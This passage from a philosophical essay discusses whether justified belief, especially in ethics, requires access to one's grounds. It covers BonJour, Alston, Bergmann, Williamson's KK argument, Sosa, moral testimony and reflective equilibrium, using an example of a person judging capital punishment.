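Plantinga asks why it would be irresponsible simply to trust one's memory of having had breakfast. BonJour himself allows people to believe that 2 + 1 = 3 because they can see that it must be true, without further argument that such insights are reliable. Plantinga suspects him of arbitrarily favoring reason, and quotes the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote of reason and perception that "they came both out of the same shop". But Plantinga grants some basis for treating the two differently, because people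 have often discovered that their senses had misled them.

### The doxastic presumption

Irene can accept the first premise only if she has some idea of what she believes. BonJour (1988), in *Reply to Moser*, explains why this is a problem for a coherentist. Her belief that she has a certain system of beliefs could be mistaken, so it seems to need justification. On a coherence theory, it would be justified by cohering with her system. But she can check that it coheres only by relying on the same belief about what her system contains.

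BonJour's solution is the *doxastic presumption*, the presumption that a person's picture of her own beliefs is at least approximately right. Irene can use coherence to settle whether she holds a particular belief, but she has to take the picture as a whole for granted. All empirical justification then becomes conditional, since justifying a belief shows that *if* the presumption is correct, the belief is likely to be true.

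Moser (1988), in *Internalism and Coherentism*, argues that nobody can combine the two views in his title in the way BonJour does. As an internalist, BonJour requires access to the fact that a belief coheres with the rest. This access either involves making a judgment or it does not. If it does not, BonJour cannot say that it justifies anything, because he rejects the foundationalist idea that an experience can justify a belief without itself needing justification. If it does involve a judgment, the judgment needs justification too. For any belief P and system of beliefs B, this produces a series:

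- A1: My beliefs are B, and P coheres with B.
- A2: My beliefs are B, and A1 coheres with B.
- A3: My beliefs are B, and A2 coheres with B.

The series never ends, and each member is a new, more complicated belief. Moser expects BonJour to stop it by exempting the first judgment from the need for justification. Moser says this would leave BonJour no reason to be a coherentist, because BonJour rejects foundationalism for granting such exemptions.

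BonJour replies that every theory of knowledge fails without background assumptions, and that the question is which theory can succeed with the weakest ones. This is a reasonable reply to a skeptic, but a less convincing one to Moser, who objects that BonJour allows himself a kind of starting point he denies to others. Michael Williams, quoted in Hauptli's *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5* (2013), argues similarly that if the presumption has no credibility of its own, an internalist cannot let it justify anything, and if it has some, it works like a foundation.

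BonJour could avoid the problem by giving up internalism, but he thinks that coherentism would then have no point. If facts a believer cannot detect can justify her beliefs, it is much simpler to say that reliable perception justifies them directly. This is an objection to the combination of coherentism and externalism that Bailey suggested for Thagard. The objection is weaker in ethics, where someone who took the simpler route would have to say which processes reliably produce true moral beliefs.

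BonJour eventually gave up coherentism. According to Zalabardo, he came to accept that experience can justify beliefs directly, but he still rejected externalism.

Even if the doxastic presumption is legitimate, it only lets Irene assume that she knows roughly what she believes. She would still have to work out how coherent those beliefs are, and Goldman, among others, doubts that people can do this in the time they have.

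### Alston's charge of level confusion

Alston thinks that much of the access requirement's appeal comes from a mistake. Philosophers who do not distinguish his levels see what is required to be justified in believing that one is justified, and assume that being justified requires the same thing.

Alston criticizes Keith Lehrer, among others. Lehrer, a coherentist, held that if something looks red to a person, she is not justified in believing that it is red unless she has information that conditions are normal. Alston agrees that conditions must be normal, but asks why she must know that they are. She needs that information to find out whether her belief is justified, though that does not mean she needs it for the belief to be justified. Alston says that whether a meal nourishes someone depends on what is in it, not on whether she knows that it isn't made of cardboard.

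He also gives two examples in which someone seems to know something without meeting the requirement. His dog knows that a walk is coming because it sees him getting out the chain, but it has no concept of one proposition supporting another. And a man who has never wondered whether his local newspaper is reliable can still learn the local news from it, if the paper is in fact reliable.

Another of Alston's targets, Bruce Aune, argued that sensible people never accept a claim just because someone makes it, but also consider who made it and under what conditions. Alston replies that this describes someone deciding whether to accept another person's claim. Irene's brother needs reason to think that she is justified in believing something if he is to believe it on her word, but she may be justified without any such evidence about herself.

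Alston's diagnosis does not refute BonJour, who distinguishes the two levels and deliberately requires both. Alston says only that whether unreflective justification exists needs careful consideration, and that people cannot consider it while they confuse the levels. He offers rival examples against BonJour. It seems right to say that the dog knows it is going for a walk, and wrong to say that Norman knows where the President is, although neither could defend its belief. One difference is that the dog has seen the chain before other walks, while Norman has no similar experience to rely on. If this is the relevant difference, the examples suggest that a believer needs grounds but need not be able to assess them.

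Hauptli raises a different worry in *Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism*. Rationalists who think people should justify all their commitments can use Alston's distinction to avoid the skeptic's challenge, since they may be justified without being able to show it. But Hauptli thinks they would then be holding their commitments on faith. The objection has some force against someone who claims to have *established* her view, but much less against someone who claims only to be justified in holding it.

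### The regress of levels

Alston discusses a regress argument that he takes from the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus. To be justified, a belief must satisfy some valid principle of justification. If the believer must also be justified in thinking that it does, this second belief must satisfy a principle too, she must be justified in thinking so, and the series seems to have no end. Alston answers that "the regress never gets started", because the original belief needs only that the principle exist and apply to it. The believer needs to be justified in thinking that it does only if she is to be justified in the higher-level belief that she is justified.

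Someone who accepts the access requirement cannot give this answer. In *BonJour's 'Basic Antifoundationalist Argument'*, Howard-Snyder applies BonJour's version of the requirement to a man who believes that there is a cup in front of him. According to what Howard-Snyder calls BonJour's Rule, the man is justified only if he justifiably believes that this belief has a certain feature, and that beliefs with the feature are highly likely to be true. But the Rule also applies to this second belief, so he needs a further justified belief about it, and so on. He therefore needs infinitely many justified beliefs to be justified in believing that the cup is there.

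BonJour answered that the believer need not hold these beliefs explicitly. Perhaps the man has them in the sense that he would agree with each one if he considered it. Howard-Snyder reports that he can barely understand the fourth belief in the series for a moment or two, and would certainly hesitate before agreeing with it. Besides, a person can be disposed to believe something without believing it. A man talking too loudly in a restaurant might admit it at once if someone pointed it out, but he need not have believed it before.

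One could restrict the Rule to the beliefs that foundationalists call basic, but Howard-Snyder sees no principled reason to do so. A more promising idea is to require only that the man *would* be justified in the further beliefs if he held them, without requiring him to hold any. But a foundationalist can accept this condition, so BonJour would lose his argument against foundationalism.

Howard-Snyder also denies that responsible believers must follow the Rule. A woman might do everything she can to find out whether something is true and still be convinced by an argument with a flaw she could not have noticed. She has not been irresponsible, even though she has no good argument. And if nobody can have infinitely many justified beliefs, nobody is irresponsible for lacking them.

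The regress is a serious objection to the third of the four demands if that demand applies to every justified belief. Irene would need a justified belief that her view is the more coherent one, and that belief would have to meet a similar demand. An internalist can require only one such further belief, but then has to explain why the belief about capital punishment needs one and the belief about coherence does not.

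### Bergmann's dilemma

Michael Bergmann turned the regress into half of a more general argument, in *A Dilemma for Internalism*, and in his book *Justification without Awareness* (2006). It targets even internalists who ask for much less than BonJour does. In outline:

1. Internalists say that a belief is justified only if the believer is aware, or could become aware by reflection, of something that contributes to its justification.
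2. This awareness is either strong or weak. In strong awareness, she thinks of the thing as relevant to whether her belief is true or justified. In weak awareness, she does not.
3. If internalists require strong awareness, they face a vicious regress, and nobody is justified in believing anything.
4. If they require only weak awareness, they lose their main reason for being internalists, which is their verdict on Norman.
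5. Either result is a good reason to reject internalism.

To see why Bergmann accepts the third step, suppose Jack believes there is a white ball in front of him because he is having a certain visual experience. Strong awareness requires him to think of the experience as relevant to the truth of his belief. An arbitrary thought would not help him, so this thought must be justified too. He then needs to be aware of something that supports it and to think of that as relevant, and so on. Requiring only that he be able to do this helps little, because he would still need the ability to think infinitely many thoughts of increasing complexity.

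For the fourth step, suppose Jack is aware of his visual experience but does not connect it with his belief. Then it is still an accident from his perspective that the belief is true. Internalists who say Norman is unjustified for this reason should say the same about Jack.

Hasan rejects the fourth step and defends Richard Fumerton's view that people can be directly acquainted with facts. A woman with a headache can be acquainted with her headache, with her thought that she has one, and with the correspondence between them. Everything that makes the thought true is then before her mind, and Hasan thinks requiring her to classify the headache as evidence too would be excessive. This seems plausible for headaches, but it would not help Irene much. She has not made the comparison that would show her view to be more coherent than every rival, so that fact is not before her mind in the way a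 headache is.

*How Seemings Resolve Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism*, by Blake McAllister, appeals instead to how things seem to the believer. A seeming is not a belief, so it arguably needs no justification, and no regress begins. Irene could easily meet this kind of requirement. Her views may seem to her to fit together even if she has never noticed that her approval of air strikes on sleeping soldiers clashes with her principle about the defenceless. But access in this sense does not show that her view is in fact the more coherent one.

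The dilemma also does not apply to internalists who require no awareness. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee hold that justification depends only on a person's mental states, so two people with the same mental states are justified to the same degree. On this view, the coherence of Irene's beliefs could help justify them even if she cannot detect it, because how her beliefs fit together is a fact about her mind. Guarini therefore needs an internalism that requires access.

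### Knowing that one knows

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues against the KK principle, the claim that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. His example is Mr. Magoo, a man with poor eyesight judging the height of a distant tree.

Suppose that the tree is 50 feet tall. Magoo can see that it is not 10 feet tall, but he cannot distinguish heights that are only one foot apart, and he knows this about himself. So for every number n, he knows the following:

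(M) If the tree is n + 1 feet tall, I do not know that it is not n feet tall.

M rests on the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. If the tree were 31 feet tall and Magoo believed it was not 30, he would be right only by luck, since a 30-foot tree would have looked the same to him. Now assume that the KK principle is true and that Magoo knows whatever he deduces from what he knows.

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 10 feet tall.
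2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. By M, he knows that if the tree were 11 feet tall, he would not know that it is not 10.
4. He deduces that the tree is not 11 feet tall, and so he knows this too.

He can repeat the reasoning to rule out 12 feet, then 13. After 40 rounds he knows the tree is not 50 feet tall. But it is 50 feet tall, and nobody can know something false. At least one of the assumptions must be wrong, and Williamson rejects the KK principle.

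Suppose, as a simple model, that Magoo always knows the tree's height to within five feet and no better. Since the tree is 50 feet tall, he knows that it is between 45 and 55. But for all he knows it is 55, and in that case he would know only that it was between 50 and 60. So he does not know that he knows it is at most 55. He knows that he knows only that it is between 40 and 60, and each further level of knowing that he knows widens the range by another five feet on either side.

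Margins for error also limit what Irene could find out about coherence, even with a computer to do the calculation. In her small network, opposing all executions scored 13, and executing Bernardo scored 11 plus the weight of her feeling that he deserved it. Suppose this weight is 1.95, so that her view wins by 13 to 12.95, but that she can judge the strength of her own feelings only to within 0.1. For all she can tell, the weight is 2.05 and the other view wins. Her view is the more coherent one, and she is not in a position to know it. (With the original weight of 1, she could know.)

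Critics have mostly attacked M. *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge* (Dokic and Égré 2009) argues that Williamson conflates different kinds of knowledge. M is plausible for what Magoo knows by looking. But he learns that the tree is not 11 feet tall partly by reasoning about his eyesight, so M does not apply to that knowledge and the second round cannot begin. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (Assaf Sharon and Levi Spectre 2008) similarly argues that the key premise is ambiguous and does not support the argument when stated properly.

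Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, finds cases in which Williamson's reason for requiring a margin does not hold because the quantity could not easily have been slightly different. For example, if Magoo were looking at a pole that a factory always makes to exactly the same length, there would be no similar situation in which the pole was a foot shorter and his belief was false.

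Recent defenders of the KK principle tend to be externalists, although philosophers had usually taken externalism to be a reason for rejecting it. Daniel Greco's *Could KK Be OK?* (2014) defends the principle with a simple account on which, roughly, a person knows something if she is in a state that normally occurs only when that thing is true. Suppose that Magoo estimates the tree at 47 feet and that his estimates are normally off by no more than five. He knows that it is between 42 and 52 feet tall. In every normal situation in which he makes that estimate, he knows the same thing, so he also knows that he knows it. This account conflicts with M because it implies that if the tree is 42 feet tall, Magoo knows that it is not 41, although he cannot see the difference.

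Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle* (2018), argue that a person can find out that she knows something without separate evidence about herself. She finds out whether she believes that it will rain by thinking about the weather, not about her own mind. Das and Salow think she can find out whether she knows it in much the same way. If she does know that it will rain, this method reliably leads her to the true belief that she knows it.

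In *Moore's Paradox and the Accessibility of Justification* (2012), Declan Smithies argues that anyone who has justification to believe something also has justification to believe that they have that justification. Otherwise, he argues, someone might have justification to believe "capital punishment is wrong, but I have no justification to believe that it is", which sounds absurd. He can grant that Williamson's argument is right about knowledge, because his own principle is about justification, and he denies that having justification to believe something requires a margin for error. He also avoids the regress, because he requires only that the higher-level justification exist, not that the person form the higher-level beliefs. An externalist might answer that justification for the absurd belief requires positive support for its second half, which a person who merely has no evidence about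 her own justification lacks.

None of these defenses gives BonJour what he wanted. On Das and Salow's account, if Norman knew where the President was, he could conclude that he knew it just by thinking about the President's location. He would still have no evidence that he was clairvoyant, and nothing to offer anyone who doubted him. So even if the KK principle is true, Irene may be unable to argue that her view is the more coherent one.

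### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

Ernest Sosa offers a compromise on which both sides are partly right. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is *apt* if it hits the target because of the archer's skill rather than a lucky gust of wind. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. Sosa calls apt belief *animal knowledge*. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he says that a person has *reflective knowledge* if she also aptly believes that her belief is apt.

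Alston's dog has animal knowledge that it is going for a walk. If clairvoyance counts as a competence, Norman has animal knowledge of where the President is, but not reflective knowledge. The regress does not arise, because the higher-level belief only has to be apt, and the believer does not need a third belief about it.

Sosa's earlier paper *The Raft and the Pyramid* shows how many other beliefs can support an ordinary one. Someone who thinks that driving tonight will be dangerous probably also believes that the road will be icy, that driving on ice is dangerous and that the weather forecast is reliable. She can hold these beliefs without having thought about how well they fit together. Reflective knowledge requires her to have some view of how well placed she is to judge, and to get this right through her competence at judging such things. If she judges her own competence badly, reflecting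 on it does not improve her position.

Guarini's reflective justification resembles Sosa's reflective knowledge, though Guarini also wants people to be able to use their reasons in argument. Sosa's distinction is compatible with both Bailey's claim that Irene could have the lesser status without access to the ranking and Guarini's claim that she lacks the better one. It doesn't settle whether the lesser status is good enough for someone who thinks the state should stop executing people.

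### Which demands each author accepts

The four demands were about coherence, but they apply to any theory if one replaces "is more coherent than its rivals" with "has whatever property justifies beliefs". In his paper on level confusions, Alston accepts only the first demand. He later added that a justified believer's grounds must be of a kind people can usually become aware of, but not that she must be able to tell whether they are adequate. Bergmann also accepts only the first, though he thinks a person loses her justification if she comes to believe she has none. Feldman and Conee require that the justifying property be mental, which falls short of the second demand.

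BonJour accepts the third demand. He sometimes says only that the justification must be available to the believer in principle, which is closer to the second demand, but he requires a justified belief when he argues against foundationalists. Moser rejects the third demand because he wants internalists to find a kind of access that does not consist in justified belief. Hasan also rejects it, since he defends internalists who require only weak awareness.

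Smithies's position lies between the second and third views. He holds that a justified person always has good grounds for believing that she is justified, but she need not have formed that belief and may not be clever enough to form it on those grounds. Irene could therefore meet his requirement even if, as Guarini says, she cannot make the comparison.

Williamson, Greco, and Das and Salow write about knowledge. Williamson denies that people who know something can always find out that they know it, so he rejects the fourth demand, and even the second, as conditions on knowledge. Greco, Das and Salow think that anyone who knows something is in a position to meet the fourth, but they do not require the knower to have evidence of being reliable. Sosa requires animal knowledge to meet only the first demand and reflective knowledge to meet the fourth, though the knowing in the fourth can itself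 be animal knowledge.

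## Whether moral claims carry a stronger demand than other claims

Irene may need more than a dog does, even if Alston is right that a dog can know it is going for a walk without being able to defend the belief. She wants the state to stop executing people, and those who disagree can ask her why they should go along with that. It would seem odd if she had simply copied the view from someone else. No map or measuring instrument can show whether she or her brother is the better judge of moral questions. Each of these might be a reason to accept the access requirement in ethics even if it fails elsewhere.

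### Claims that other people can challenge

If Irene campaigns against the death penalty, she is asking the relatives of murdered people to accept a law they may hate. John Rawls, in a 1985 paper that Kauppinen and Hirvelä quote, wrote that "justification is always addressed to others who disagree with us". He thought it therefore has to start from common ground. Rawls had political principles in mind, but Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, mentions a similar view of moral thinking in general. Allan Gibbard and T. M. Scanlon suggest that it is at least sometimes a search for ways of acting that one could justify to others.

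This is a good reason for Irene to have an answer ready, but it concerns whether she can show that she is justified, not whether she is justified. If she has excellent grounds and gets too flustered to state them, she may fail to give the relatives something she owes them, but her grounds are still excellent. She also owes them a reason for abolishing executions, and they would be puzzled, perhaps offended, if she told them instead that her system of beliefs scored higher than theirs.

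Adam Leite thinks that being justified depends on being able to justify, because people help determine what their reasons are by sincerely committing themselves to them. In *On Justifying and Being Justified* (2004), he attacks what he calls the spectatorial conception of justification, on which the facts about a person's mind and history settle whether she is justified, and she merely reports that status when she justifies her belief. Suppose Irene thinks carefully, concludes that she opposes executions because they kill a defenceless person, and is prepared to give up the belief if that turns out to be a bad reason. On the spectatorial conception, she might still be unjustified, because her fondness for a singer might be what actually sustains her belief. Leite objects that this makes her a bystander to her own beliefs.

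The weak point is that people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. If Irene's opposition to executions vanished the day the singer changed his mind, most of us would say that her stated reason was never her real one. Leite's argument also applies to all beliefs, even those about train times, so it gives ethics no special status.

Leite connects being justified in a belief with being able to defend it, but Michael Rescorla separates the two. In *Epistemic and Dialectical Regress* (2009), he defends a strict rule for argument, under which a speaker must answer any challenge to what she asserts. Irene's brother could then keep asking "why?" until she had nothing left to say. Leite and others avoid this result by holding that a "why?" with no reason for doubt behind it does not always need an answer. Rescorla accepts the result because he thinks the rule applies to arguing and not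 to believing. Irene may be unable to go on asserting her premise to her brother and yet be fully justified in believing it. Rescorla is a foundationalist about that kind of justification.

Even if Leite is right, Irene only needs to be able to state her reasons and answer sensible doubts about them. She needs to show that her view is more coherent than its rivals only if she has used that as an argument. So the fact that moral claims are open to challenge does not support Guarini's demand for access to the ranking.

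### Taking moral views on trust

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* compares two cases of taking someone's word. Luc asks Sarah, who knows a lot of geography, where Tartu is. She says it is in Estonia, and he believes her. John asks Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, whether he may eat meat. She says he may, and he believes her. John's deference seems suspicious in a way that Luc's does not. Sarah McGrath raised this difference as a difficulty for moral realism in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and relying on those people should be no odder than relying on a geographer.

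McGrath limits the puzzle to *pure* deference. It isn't strange for John to ask a friend which charity saves the most lives per dollar, because he is relying on her only for a fact. It also isn't strange for him to ask a colleague to help grade a paper by a student who has disrupted his class all semester, because he is worried about his own bias. But his deference is pure, and does seem strange, if he slaps a man at a colloquium for interpreting his question uncharitably and his only defense is that Stephanie told him slapping was permissible in this situation.

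In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) examines several other explanations of what is wrong with John before turning to the possibility that he lacks access to what justifies his belief. She argues that testimony can pass on moral knowledge, as it does other knowledge. She doubts that the problem is just the difficulty of finding reliable advisers, because moral disagreement gives people as much reason to doubt themselves, and because people who refuse to defer usually think it is important to make up their own minds.

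Hills's own explanation is that John lacks *moral understanding*, which she describes as a set of six abilities. Suppose capital punishment is wrong because it kills a defenceless person. If Irene understands this, she can

- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong, and give one in her own words;
- conclude that it is wrong when she learns that it kills a defenceless person, and give that reason when she learns only that it is wrong;
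- make both of these inferences in similar cases, such as the shooting of prisoners of war.

A person who has merely heard that capital punishment is wrong may be able to do none of this. Explanations help only so much with these skills, which, like swimming, take practice. Hills thinks understanding is valuable partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly and lets them do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because someone told him to acts rightly, but in her view his action has no moral worth.

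Irene could have all six abilities without having any opinion on whether her views are more coherent than her brother's. Hills's account therefore supports a demand for access to reasons, but not for access to how views rank in coherence. Now suppose that Irene has no idea why executions are wrong, but her careful friend has told her that the view opposing them is the most coherent. If Irene also has good grounds for thinking that coherence justifies moral beliefs, she justifiably believes that her belief is justified, and she meets the access requirement by deferring. So the objection to moral deference cannot simply be that the person who defers fails to meet that requirement.

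Robert Hopkins's proposal is closer to an access requirement. As Hills reports it, a person needs a *right* to a moral belief, which she has only if she is aware of the reasons why the belief is true. But Hopkins regards this as a moral requirement. Someone could violate it while having very good evidence for her belief, so the requirement does not imply that moral beliefs need a different kind of evidence.

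Robert Howell thinks the problem with moral testimony concerns character. He accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, but thinks the resulting belief may be isolated from their feelings, their motives and their other moral beliefs. A coherentist would also worry about an isolated belief, but for a different reason. Hills replies that a belief taken on trust might fit in well with the rest, and that people can also have isolated beliefs about things they "just see" to be right.

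People sometimes ought to defer to others on moral questions. Karen Jones describes Peter, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but recognizes only the most blatant examples. Women he knew told him that certain men were sexist, and he could not see why. Jones thinks he should have believed them. If so, Peter could have had a justified moral belief without being able to explain why it was true, although he would have had a reason to trust the women.

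Other philosophers deny that morality is special in this respect. Hills describes Paulina Sliwa's suggestion that the standard examples mislead us because they often involve people who are ignorant of something basic, such as whether it is wrong to kill the innocent. That ignorance is alarming, but asking someone is a sensible way to remedy it. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, the puzzle results from how McGrath restricts the cases. Once she has set aside every case in which the adviser is better informed or thinks more clearly, the adviser is no more than the other person's equal, and it is odd to let an equal decide what one believes.

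This seems to me the best explanation of the meat example, but Sliwa's explanation better fits the case of a man who needs a friend to tell him that torturing babies is wrong. We would not be reassured to learn that the friend was much wiser. Together the two explanations account for most of the suspicion without any special rule for moral justification.

Philosophers also disagree about what understanding adds. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's emphasis on explanations neglects what people learn from their own experience. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with one, and argues that cooperation can produce understanding. Irene might learn more from arguing with her friend than from hearing the friend's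 verdict.

### Disagreement without a neutral check

If Luc starts to doubt Sarah, he can look Tartu up on a map. Irene has nothing like this. She could try to find out whether she or her brother is the more reliable judge by counting how often each of them has been right about moral questions, but she would have to use her own moral judgment to do the counting. The argument from disagreement, in outline, is:

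1. Irene and her brother disagree about capital punishment.
2. She cannot show that she is the more reliable judge without relying on moral views that he might dispute.
3. Someone who cannot show this should not be confident that she is right.
4. So Irene should not be confident that she is right.

In *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012), Kieran Setiya rejects the third step. On his view, the evidence for a moral belief consists of facts about the case, such as that the prisoner is defenceless, rather than facts about the believer's track record. If the facts of the case support Irene's verdict, they also support the conclusion that anyone who reached the opposite verdict is mistaken. She does not first need neutral evidence of her own reliability. Requiring such evidence is unattractive because it would force someone to stop condemning cruelty after meeting enough people who approved of it.

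Setiya holds that moral knowledge also requires a non-accidental connection between how a person forms her moral beliefs and their truth, and he looks for that connection in human nature. But a person can have this knowledge without first proving that the connection exists.

Irene's brother can reason in the same way from his own verdict. If she is right about executions, the facts support her reasoning and not his, but both may feel equally sure. This is likely to dissatisfy anyone who thinks Norman the clairvoyant has no right to his belief. One can reply that people have no neutral check on memory or the senses either, since they can test these only by relying on them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people's senses agree far more than their moral judgments do.

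Still, access to the ranking would not solve the problem. Irene and her brother might each rank first by their own weights, and they would have no neutral way to tell who was the better judge of the morality of executions. So if disagreement creates a special demand in ethics, it is a demand for independent evidence of reliability, which Irene could lack even if she knew everything about how her beliefs fit together.

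### What moral philosophers require of a believer

Russ Shafer-Landau requires relatively little for moral justification. In *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), he argues that some moral principles are self-evident, such as the principle that it is wrong, other things being equal, to take pleasure in another person's pain. On his view, anyone who adequately understands such a principle and attends to it has enough justification for believing it, even if she does not believe that it is self-evident. The principle need not seem obvious to everyone.

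Verdicts about particular cases are different, because conflicting principles may bear on them. For these verdicts, Shafer-Landau turns to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Suppose a woman's upbringing has made her very good at noticing cruelty disguised as joking. On this view, her verdicts can be justified even if she cannot say what she is responding to. BonJour would compare her to Norman. The comparison is less convincing for self-evident principles, since a person who considers one at least has in mind what justifies her belief.

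The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* counts contextualism as a traditional approach alongside foundationalism and coherentism. Mark Timmons defends a version of it in *Morality Without Foundations* (1999). He thinks that a responsible person can hold some moral beliefs without having any reasons for them, and can use them to support others. Which beliefs these are depends on the context. If Irene and her brother both think that killing a defenceless person is wrong, she can rely on this principle without defending it when they argue about executions. If she later meets a philosopher with a serious argument against it, she has to respond. She has to anticipate only the doubts that a responsible person in her position would take seriously.

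Timmons's view is plausible as a description of how people argue, but more troubling as an account of who has believed responsibly. A slave owner whose neighbors all approved of slavery might never have encountered a doubt about it that they took seriously. Timmons can say that the man believed responsibly but was wrong, yet many people would also want to say that he should have thought harder.

David Brink requires much more. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), he argues, much as BonJour does, that a justified believer needs a reason to think that beliefs like hers are likely to be true. No belief can provide such a reason for itself, so Brink concludes that there are no foundations and that justification comes from coherence. Irene would need to think something like "I formed this view calmly and knew the relevant facts, and views formed that way tend to be right."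 Many people could say this about some of their moral beliefs, but they could not say that no other system of beliefs is more coherent than theirs. According to Beisbart and Brun's *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), however, Brink holds that reflective equilibrium requires maximum coherence.

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord is also a coherentist, but his view is easier to separate from the access requirement. Kauppinen and Hirvelä quote his claim that a person's beliefs become more justified as she approaches wide reflective equilibrium. This claim is about how her beliefs are related, and it could be true of someone who had never thought about the matter. Sayre-McCord begins *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory* by saying that moral knowledge is as much knowing how to act, react and feel as knowing that certain things are right or wrong. People often cannot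 explain what they know how to do.

Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, had earlier warned against confusing this kind of coherence with tidiness. He calls a moral *theory* coherent if its principles never conflict, each is linked to the others by a chain of justification, and together they answer every moral question the theory recognizes. Utilitarianism, which derives everything from the single principle of maximizing the good, does very well by these criteria. But a theory can meet all three without implying a single verdict that anyone finds attractive. Sayre-McCord even argues that this sort of coherence in one of our working theories is overwhelming evidence that the theory is wrong. So Irene should not conclude that her beliefs support one another just because she can derive them from one principle.

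In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that an adequate account of why people act morally must be one they could accept and still think it made sense to act morally. One of her examples is a lawyer whose client has left two wills. The older will gives his money to medical research. The newer one is valid and gives it to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer could suppress the newer will, but she strongly disapproves of doing so. She might then come to believe a theory like David Hume's, according to which she disapproves of injustice because she sympathizes with the people it usually harms, and the feeling persists out of habit even when a particular injustice would do more good than harm. If she came to believe this, she may wonder why she should let the feeling stop her.

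Irene can ask the same sort of question about herself. She would probably lose confidence in her opposition to executions if she discovered that she held it only because a singer did, but she might well keep it if she discovered that her brain had settled on it because it fits most of what she believes and cares about. It can be true that she would keep her view after such a discovery even if she never makes it, so Korsgaard's test does not require her to know already why she holds the view. Turning a test for motives into a condition on justified belief would also take a further argument.

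### Whether equilibrium is enough

Moral philosophers who value coherence usually have reflective equilibrium in mind. So the access requirement raises the questions of whether being in equilibrium is enough to justify a person's beliefs and whether she has to know that she is in it.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that reflective equilibrium is not enough. Their objection is that someone could follow the method perfectly and end up with an unreasonable view because she started with unreasonable judgments. They imagine a person who begins with the considered judgment that everyone is morally required to kill someone at random now and then, and who still believes this when she reaches equilibrium. They do not object that careful people might reach different equilibria, because if moral facts are independent of us, no method is guaranteed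 to find them.

If this example works, it also shows that access would not help. Even if the would-be killer knew that her beliefs cohered perfectly, it would be no more reasonable for her to believe that she should kill people.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä discuss Yuri Cath's reply that a single dreadful judgment would not survive the process if the person's other beliefs were normal, because it would conflict with nearly all of them. For it to survive, she would need many dreadful judgments, and probably some strange background theories too. Cath thinks it is then no longer obvious that she is unreasonable rather than just very badly wrong.

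Kauppinen and Hirvelä take a middle position. They compare Anna, who has tested the belief about random killing in every way the method recommends, with Bella, who holds the same belief without having tested it. They grant that neither is justified but think that only Anna has inquired responsibly. They conclude that reflective equilibrium is better understood as a method of inquiry that aims at moral understanding. They also hold that justification does not require coherence, since a person can know that it is wrong to bomb innocent civilians while accepting a misguided moral theory that permits it. But she does not understand why it is wrong or what would have to change for it to be permissible.

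Beisbart and Brun defend the link with justification, but only by building more into equilibrium than coherence. Their ideal has four conditions:

- The person's commitments and principles support one another and fit her background theories.
- Her theory serves goals such as simplicity and breadth.
- She has not revised her original commitments so much that she has changed the subject. Someone who denies that promises have any force, for example, no longer has a theory of promises.
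- Some of her final commitments have credibility that does not come from coherence.

They can use the last condition to answer the example of random killing, if that judgment and the ones supporting it have no credibility of their own. But they leave the question of which commitments have such credibility to other theories, such as theories of memory or intuition. They assume that normal people can tell reasonably well which of their commitments are credible, and they say that anyone who is not a skeptic has to assume this. They add that it is unfair to expect a method of justification to turn any input into sensible results, since what is justified for one person may not be justified for another. They are defending the kind of justification a person needs to understand a subject through a theory, which they distinguish from the kind required for knowledge.

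In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight also combines coherence with starting points that are fallible but have some credibility of their own. He adds that a person should seek out experiences that might correct her biases. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women, even one with no philosophical arguments. If Knight is right, Irene could work through every argument about the death penalty and still not have done enough, because she had never met a prisoner or a murder victim's family.

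Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, is much less sympathetic to the method, which he thinks makes sense only where there is a specific reason to trust it. Linguists, for example, can build a grammar by adjusting rules to speakers' judgments. A language has to be shared to be useful, so its speakers cannot all be systematically wrong about it. Millgram thinks the method fails in moral theory, and he suggests a different use for equilibrium. When a person notices that her views have settled into one, she should take it as a signal to try out her critics' views. On this proposal, knowing that one has reached equilibrium is useful mainly as a reason to start doubting.

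### Whether a person has to know that she has reached it

Kauppinen and Hirvelä build knowledge of coherence into their definition of reflective equilibrium. But when they discuss justification, they think the method does better if it requires that a person's beliefs actually support one another and that she formed her considered judgments reliably. She will then not always be in a position to know whether she has followed the method. They also warn against giving her own opinion on this too much weight, because some versions of the method are so permissive that she could reach equilibrium just by coming to believe that her principles and judgments cohere, even if they do not.

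Beisbart and Brun's four conditions do not require the person to know that she has met them. They say that checking whether a position is at least as good as every alternative "seems out of reach" for people, who cannot even survey the alternatives. Rawls had already limited the comparison to theories we know of or can think of, and Catherine Elgin, another defender of reflective equilibrium, had limited it to those available. Beisbart and Brun treat equilibrium as an ideal that a person can approach. Irene could then make progress, and might even have evidence of it, without knowing how far she still had to go.

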